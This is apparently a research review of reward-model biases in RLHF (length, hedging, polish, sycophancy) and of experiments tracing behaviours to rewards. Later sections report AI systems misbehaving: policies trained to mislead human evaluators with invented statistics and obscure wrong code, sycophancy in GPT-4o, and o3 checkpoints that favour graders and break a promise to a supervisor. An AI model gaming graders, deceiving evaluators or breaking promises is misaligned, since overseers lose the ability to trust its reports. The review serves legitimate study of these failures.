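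Hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Some penalty is fair, because a plain correct answer is more useful than a doubtful one. A hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct one, because the hedge warns the reader. But on one set of maths questions, the four newer models scored it higher at most 5.6% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured the hedge on one set of factual questions, so the penalty is not universal.

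A policy often can't tell whether its answer is right, so if hedging lowers its score either way, it will score best by always sounding sure. The result from Fein and colleagues is good evidence that a reward model can contain an incentive for misplaced confidence, although it rests on one stock phrase, and they did not ask people to judge the same pairs. The human preference data gave mixed results on confidence, so the penalty for hedging may again be stronger in reward models than in raters.

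### Finding features without a list

All these tests start with a feature that someone already suspects of affecting the score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose reasons why one response scored higher than another. A reason passed only if adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring response raised that response's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response lowered that response's score. GPT-4o's unaided explanations passed 35 to 38% of the time and the trained explainers' passed 38 to 48% of the time, so even a plausible explanation needs testing before anyone relies on it.

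Using 50 pairs scored by the open reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features. These include padding, assertive wording, precise statements of uncertainty such as "80–90% confidence", and what the paper calls "polished prestige style", such as writing "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" instead of "You can expect around 70% accuracy." A reward model might therefore penalise a vague hedge but reward a numerical one that sounds more expert, though the findings on vague and numerical hedges come from different models.

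One of their examples shows how much polish can raise a score. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong responses, giving 2.4 points to one that stated the answer as 4 with 95% confidence and 4.8 to one that used neat numbered steps to reach 24. Removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the second response's score by 3.6 points.

### Repairing the reward model

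Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

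Miscalibration fell most for jargon and vagueness, by 17 and 23 points. For length, skew fell by about 15 points, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4, with a 95% interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. The repaired models chose short answers more often, but it is unclear whether they did so in the pairs where people preferred the short answer. Miscalibration for structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, probably because the models already agreed with people and the counterexamples taught them to penalize structure. In every new pair, the feature appears only in the losing response, so a model can learn that the feature is bad in itself.

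Some of the benefit of counterexamples may also come from the extra training. He et al. compared a similar repair with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of reward-model exploits, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with counterexamples and to 76.2% with ordinary data. Bharadwaj et al. did not make this comparison.

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead of retraining it. Just before it gives a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct answers and over short ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

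$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, this removes all of that part. In a made-up example with two numbers, h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0), and the score is half of h's first number plus its second, which gives 5.5. The repair changes h to (0, 4) and the score to 4, so verbosity no longer contributes to the score.

This brought the results for long and short answers much closer together in most models, as the table shows. DeBERTa's accuracy returned to chance, since removing a bias doesn't add the ability to do maths. Removing a similar direction for hedging reduced the average hedging penalty to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair and did not change after the hedging repair. But the strength of the repair can matter. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked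 whether the level that scored best matched the reward model's own accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where stated confidence had been more informative.

This repair did not work well for sycophancy. On a mixed set of questions, removing a direction for agreement cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut agreement with users' correct suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreeing with a mistake and accepting a correction seem to depend on much the same internal activity.

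Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant. For example, all five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for resistance is weaker here, because removing one direction left a classifier close to chance at identifying style in four of the five models. The paper itself treats that result as a sign of a simple bias. None of these studies trained a policy on a repaired reward model, so they don't show whether the repairs hold up in training.

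### Where the test goes wrong

The rewrites are the weakest part of the method. Even the exercise answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues use to illustrate length also differ in content. Removing a feature also seems harder than adding one. When He and colleagues directly instructed GPT-5-mini to rewrite responses, it rated its own additions 9.4 out of 10 and its removals 8.0. Finding the relevant passages first raised the rating for removals to 9.3.

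The instructions need checking as well. In the appendix to Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper, the prompt for undoing structure is identical to the one for undoing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, since people showed a strong preference in the structure pairs, but if they did use that prompt, the 89.5% measures something else.

After Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and split votes, only 89 length pairs with human judgments remained, which gives the 33.7% a margin of about 10 points either way. The three raters' agreement score for length was 71.9%, where a two-to-one vote counts as two thirds, so they were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Choosing at random between the two answers would have made them unanimous on 25%, though the option to vote for a tie lowers that figure. The majority vote is so uncertain that even a reward model that matched typical readers would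 often disagree with it. For vagueness, the three judges were the authors themselves, who knew what they were testing.

Using AI judges instead of people would make the samples larger, but the judges may have the bias under test. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of such judges, found that when people called a comparison a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard any rewritten pair in which the better response no longer seemed better. Only 291 of their 500 length pairs remained, fewer than for any other feature. Some of the discarded pairs had probably lost content in the rewriting, but if Gemini also favours long answers, it discarded some pairs that would have exposed the bias.

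## How to show that training on the reward produced the behaviour

A reward model that scores long answers higher does not always make a policy write longer ones. The policy may already write at length because it imitates its fine-tuning examples, or training may be too short for the reward to have an effect. Comparing the policy before and after RLHF shows whether that stage changed its answers, but not whether the reward caused the change, because the prompts, length limit and training algorithm could also affect length. A better experiment is to train the same base policy twice, changing only the reward.

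### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They used three sources of preferences: people's ratings of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and AI-generated conversations in which one answer came from a prompt asking for unhelpful output (RLCD). For each source, they trained a reward model, then used it to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time.

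Scores and length both rose in all three cases. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured the gain within each band. Suppose there are only two bands, and training raises the score of short answers from 0 to 0.1 and of long answers from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the average score rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The gain within each band is 0.1, so about 14% of the 0.7-point gain came from something other than length.

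The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, whatever they say. AI judges that simulate human raters compared the trained policies' answers with the base policy's:

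| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Length after ordinary RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length of the longest of eight base answers | 141 | 249 | 117 |
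| Win rate of the longest of eight base answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is the least reliable, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. When the researchers tripled the penalty for moving away from the base policy (β of about 8 instead of 25), the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%, which is still small.

A reward for length alone did about as well as a learned reward model on all three sources. The AI judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the longest of eight base answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won less often. Training on length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to write more descriptive answers, because the KL penalty discouraged it from gaining length through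 repetition. The similar win rates therefore don't prove that ordinary RLHF taught the policy nothing except length.

Another experiment in the same paper gives the best evidence that the reward caused the growth. The researchers removed pairs from the preference data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On Stack, this changed the correlation between length and score from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained on the new reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the base policy. The judges preferred these answers to those of the ordinary RLHF policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same treatment barely changed the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. The base policy and algorithm were the same in each comparison, so answer length depended on the reward.

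### Stopping the growth in a newer model

RLHF still lengthens answers in newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an open reward model from Skywork. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. They then repeated the training with a method they call GR3, which reduces the reward of longer answers. Here are the results on two chat benchmarks:

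| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled answer length. GR3 produced slightly higher scores with almost no increase in length, so the improvement didn't require the extra thousand tokens. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. With GR3, the score rose to 44.1 and answers grew to only 859 tokens.

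Many earlier methods subtract a penalty for length from the reward. The policy can then gain by writing a very short answer even if the answer is bad, and Li and colleagues found that this shortcut dominated training at every penalty strength they tried. GR3 multiplies the reward instead:

$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the effect, which was 0.33 in the main experiments. Suppose a group's average length is 1,500 tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens keeps 82% of its reward and an answer of 2,000 tokens keeps 69%. If both are good and have a reward of 0.9, the shorter one scores 0.11 higher. If both are bad and have a reward of 0.1, the shorter one scores only 0.01 higher, so the policy gains little from being brief and wrong. (The method needs rewards that are never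 negative, since shrinking a negative reward would favour the longer answer. Li and colleagues meet this condition because they convert each score to a number between 0 and 1, a step they took to make training more stable.)

Using the group's average also allows longer answers to hard prompts than to easy ones. The researchers looked for the largest α at which an answer with the group's best reward and average length would almost always score at least the group's mean. With α at 1, answers became much shorter but improved less.

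Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the doubling to a preference for length in the reward model, but GR3 doesn't test this directly, because it adds a reward for brevity and leaves the reward model unchanged. Training on a repaired reward model, as Singhal and colleagues did with balanced data, would be a better test. The result also adds to the evidence that testing a reward model on maths alone is misleading. Fein and colleagues found that three Skywork reward models penalised padded maths solutions, yet training on a Skywork model doubled the length of chat answers.

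### When the algorithm favours length

The training algorithm can also make answers longer, even if no rater or reward model prefers long ones. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this effect in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train the reasoning model R1-Zero. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

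GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the words in the answer more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The original version of the algorithm then averages over the tokens in each answer, so the push on each token is

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

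where |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i. For example, suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct | 200 | 1 | +1 | +0.0050 |
| Wrong | 100 | 0 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong | 400 | 0 | −1 | −0.0025 |

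The two wrong answers have the same reward, but training discourages each token of the long one only a quarter as strongly. Over many updates, this favours longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that answers grow longer overall when most are wrong and shorter when most are right.

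Someone who tested only the reward would miss this effect. Every wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length, so Δ, the gap in reward between equally good answers of different lengths, is zero. The advantage of longer answers comes entirely from how the algorithm converts rewards into updates.

To test the explanation, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Under both, answers grew longer at first as rewards rose. Once rewards began to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also wrote much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks. But Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so this change could also have affected length. Removing one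 term at a time would have separated the two effects.

Other evidence suggests that learning from wrong answers contributes to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. The effect may be small, though. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes it as not very significant in GRPO, because the updates from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, but more pronounced in GSPO, a newer algorithm. On 100 school maths problems, *R$^2$PO* (2026) found that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. That change could easily be chance, since only some of the 100 answers were wrong and training may have changed which ones.

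*Cliff* (2026) concludes instead that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct answers are longer than wrong ones. This follows if each token carries its answer's full advantage. In the example above, the correct answers would then contribute 100 + 200 and the wrong ones −100 − 400, for a total of −200, which favours shorter answers. If each token's advantage is divided by the answer's length, each answer contributes only +1 or −1 and the total is zero, so the calculation no longer predicts a direction. The disagreement therefore seems to be about which version of GRPO people use. The GRPO formula in Li and colleagues' paper doesn't divide by length. If their code matches it, division by length can't explain why Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length.

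The effect extends beyond GRPO and maths. When a reward model supplies the scores, the effect applies to answers that score below their group's average, rather than to wrong answers. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in all five open implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the updates noisier.

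Singhal and colleagues used Hugging Face's TRL, one of the five implementations, so some of the growth in their experiments may have come from the software. But the software can't explain why balancing the preference data on Stack made answers shorter, since they changed the data and not the algorithm.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The same approach can show whether RLHF makes a model sound more reliable than it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people judged answers from models before and after RLHF without knowing which model had written each one. In the first task, the model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the second task,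 ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. They trained a task-specific one on earlier human judgements of such arguments and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. That imitates hurried evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. RLHF had the following effects:

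| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The figures for wrong outputs cover only problems that both models got wrong, so they don't reflect a change in which problems the models could solve. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they didn't become lazier.

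Evaluators' comments suggest why they made more mistakes. Both models invented evidence, but the RLHF-trained model did it more convincingly. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it cited economic studies with precise sums for several countries, and an evaluator approved the wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics". Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One such program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

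Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, which a program earned only by passing every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they did after training on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models so misleading.

Other researchers later examined the code and found problems that the paper had not mentioned. Neither reward model was given the passage the question was about, so neither could check whether an argument was true. The training code also gave the policy only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. The policy could therefore do little except guess and argue persuasively, and in the new runs it learned to give the same answer letter about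 98% of the time. For programming tasks, the training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The critics reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain much of the failure to learn correct answers, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the model or the prompts.

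The original team replied that training software commonly shortens text, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a model of weak supervision. It is a less convincing defence of the claim that the setup was a standard RLHF pipeline, because a developer who knew that the relevant text was missing from the policy's input would normally restore it.

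The critics reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The original human results still show that a policy whose reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can learn to produce wrong answers that people find convincing. The programming result is more relevant to ordinary training, because a developer could easily rely on a few simple tests and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the size of these effects is a poor guide to how much standard RLHF increases misplaced confidence, and the question-answering results are poor evidence that it does so at all when the policy and reward model have the information they need.

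### Tracing a habit in a released model

The experiments above start with a reward and test for its effects. A developer who notices an odd habit in a released model has to work backwards from the habit to its cause, since repeating a full training run for each suspected cause would be very expensive. OpenAI's investigation of goblin metaphors shows how to do this and where the method falls short of an experiment.

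After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar, a safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning odd creatures asked for them to be included in a check of verbal tics. This first count showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at first, and traced the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

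The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This ruled out a general internet fashion as the cause, because that would have affected all personalities more evenly. It didn't show that the reward was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for "playful use of language" and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness. A model might mention goblins simply by following those instructions.

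OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for outputs with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out from the others, favouring the words in 76.2% of datasets. The covariance formula implies that even weak training pressure from such a reward would tend to make the words more common.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would show whether the word itself raised the score. Second, OpenAI didn't publish the number of datasets. The 76.2% could mean 16 out of 21 datasets, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time if the reward were equally likely to favour outputs with or without goblins. With hundreds of datasets, chance would not be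 a plausible explanation.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI had to explain why goblins also appeared elsewhere. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions in Nerdy responses had tripled from 1% to 3%, for instance, mentions elsewhere might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. This pattern is consistent with the habit spreading from the rewarded setting to others, but also with a separate cause affecting both.

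Fine-tuning can strengthen such a habit from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and those outputs then become fine-tuning examples. A reward can only amplify what a policy already produces, so each round of fine-tuning gives the next round of reinforcement more to amplify. If 1% of responses contain a tic and a reward multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, the share rises to 2.7%. If each later model starts from the previous model's share and trains on the same reward, the share reaches 6.9% in the second model and 17% in the third, about six times the first model's share. Verbosity could grow in the same way if developers fine-tune new models on long answers written by old ones.

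GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for this loop. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to stop it mentioning the creatures. Mentions in GPT-5.4 had fallen earlier, when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but that model's training was finished, so the fall shows only that fewer users were getting the prompt.

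OpenAI gave no absolute rates, so the 175% rise it reported could have started from one response in a million or one in a thousand. It also didn't say how much higher the reward scored goblin outputs, which researchers would need to know to predict how fast the habit should grow. Most importantly, it reported no run that repeated the training without the Nerdy reward and kept everything else the same, so the evidence that this reward started the habit is strong but circumstantial.

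### When several changes arrive together

The cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025 is less certain than that of the goblins. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but it also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's "early assessment" that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, which is a weaker claim than the common one that it caused the sycophancy. The company gave no figures for any of this.

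Testing each change separately could miss such a problem. Suppose the existing rewards score a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than an honest one, and two changes each shift the difference by 0.2 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.1 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher with both.

Reverting GPT-4o to its previous version removed all the update's changes at once. That is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it can't show which part was. OpenAI could have found out by training versions with every combination of the changes (eight versions for three changes, 16 for four), but it didn't report doing this. It did report directly comparing scores for goblin outputs, so there is better public evidence for what the Nerdy reward favoured than for what the thumbs-up reward favoured.

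## How to tell a habit from an aim

Training one base policy on two different rewards can show that a reward made a model long-winded, but not what the model learned from it. A model that gives the long answer about exercise may simply have a habit of writing at length. It may instead aim to impress readers and have learned that long answers usually do. Or it may aim to score well with its graders (the reward models, tests or people that judge its answers) and believe they favour length.

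The three explanations predict the same text while length pleases readers and graders alike. They make different predictions when something changes:

| Change | Habit | Aim to impress | Aim to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a brief answer | Answers shorten as far as the model has learned to obey such requests | Answers shorten, but jargon, confidence or polish increases to compensate | Answers shorten if the model believes graders check for obedience |
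| The model learns that graders dislike length, though readers still like it | No change | No change | Answers shorten |
| The model learns that graders like a new feature that means nothing to readers | No change | No change | The feature appears |

Researchers have often asked models to be brief, but this is the least informative of these tests because answers can shorten under all three explanations. It would be more useful to measure whether other impressive features increase at the same time. Dubois and colleagues and Hakim both asked for shorter answers, but they measured win rates and accuracy instead. The title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* suggests that models asked to be brief also sound less expert. If so, that would count only slightly against an aim to impress, since a short answer has less room for technical terms anyway.

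A model that aims to score well acts on its beliefs about its graders, which can be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. Similarly, a model could write long answers to score well with a grader that penalises length. Someone who checked only the reward model would find no incentive for length and might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't aiming to score well.

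### Changing what a model believes about its graders

Stating graders' preferences in the prompt can change a model's beliefs about graders, but a model with a habit of following hints would respond to that too, and a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show one model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

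The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Other researchers had used a similar technique to build a model that tries to score well with reward models. One copy of the model trains on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy sees about 9,200 documents. They describe the preferences but never show a model acting on them, since the copy might just imitate that behaviour.

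The documents need two parties with opposite preferences because an earlier version with one party failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and began using comprehensions.

Let p₁ be how often a feature appears when the grader likes it and the other party doesn't, and p₂ how often it appears when the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap in log-odds:

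$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A fixed habit gives a gap of zero, because the feature is equally common in both copies. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further toward the grader, so the method still detected the effect of the training. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its sign.

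They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. For three neutral features of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two. This is the test in the last row of the table, run on code instead of chat.

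Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse, a gap of about 4.2 in log-odds. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of about 0.7. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, so most of the change came from making it believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

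These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an aim to score well, but they come from a single training run and from programming tasks that often contain obvious clues about grading, such as unit tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might reason about graders in such tasks but rely on rules of thumb for satisfying users in ordinary chat. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task.

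The method could be adapted to verbosity. One copy of a chat model would learn from documents that graders like short answers and users like long ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. A model with a habit would write equally long answers in both cases, one that aims to score well would follow the graders' preference, and one that aims to impress would follow the users' preference. A model that aimed only to help would also follow the users' preference, so the documents would have to say that length impresses users without helping them.

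### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The gap in log-odds shows which of two parties a model sides with. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general measure, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The measure compares two predictions of what a system will choose. One assumes that the system pursues a goal with some level of skill but is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it chooses at random.

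For a single choice d in a situation s, the prediction based on the goal is

$$\pi_k(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{k\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{k\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

U is the utility, which is high when the system achieves the goal, and k is the level of skill. At k = 0 the choice is random, and as k grows the system almost always picks the best option. (This is the formula for the best possible RLHF policy, with a base policy that picks at random.) With n options, the goal-directedness of the actual policy π is

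$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_k\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\ln \pi_k(d \mid s) - \ln\tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

The score is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A score of 0 means the goal predicts the choices no better than random guessing, and the maximum with two options is ln 2, or about 0.69. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that moves toward cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

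Suppose a model can give a long answer or a short one and picks the long one 90% of the time. For the goal "be long", let U be 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one. The best prediction has k = ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives the long answer a probability of 0.9. The score is then

$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + \ln 2 \approx -0.325 + 0.693 \approx 0.37$$

The calculation uses only how often the model picks each answer. A model that writes at length out of fixed habit scores 0.37, and so does one that tries to write at length and succeeds 90% of the time. The score can distinguish them only if the situation varies.

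Now suppose the model believes that graders like long answers on half of the questions and short ones on the other half. Here are three invented models, scored for the goal "be long" and for the goal "give graders the length they like":

| Model | Score for "be long" | Score for "please graders" |
|---|---|---|
| Long 90% of the time, whatever graders like | 0.37 | 0 |
| Gives graders the length they like 90% of the time | 0 | 0.37 |
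| Long 95% of the time when graders like length, and 70% when they don't | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The last model mostly has a habit, with a weak tendency to follow the graders. The measure is therefore useful when the difference between habit and aim is a matter of degree. But k can be negative, so a model that reliably wrote the length graders disliked would also score 0.37 for pleasing them. A researcher has to check separately whether the model follows the graders' preferences or goes against them.

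MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful, because any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions. An outcome outside the text, such as whether a rater approves of the answer, would be a better goal to measure, but this requires running other policies and observing what raters do, which is expensive.

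Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system is aiming at it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues widened an agent's target from one square to four. The measured goal-directedness of even an optimal agent fell, because an agent can reach an easy target without much deliberate effort. Likewise, if a reward model gives nearly every fluent answer a high score, high scores are weak evidence that a chat model is trying to get them. The paper tested the measure only in this simulated world, so for now the measure is more useful for designing experiments on chat models than for auditing them.

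### Inferring a reward from answers

For a model trained with RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning means turning round the formula for the best possible policy, so that it gives the reward from the behaviour:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Answers that became more probable during training get higher scores. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the worked example with β = 2, training raised the share of long answers from 30% to about 54%. That is a rise of 1 in log-odds, so the formula gives the correct score gap of 0.5.

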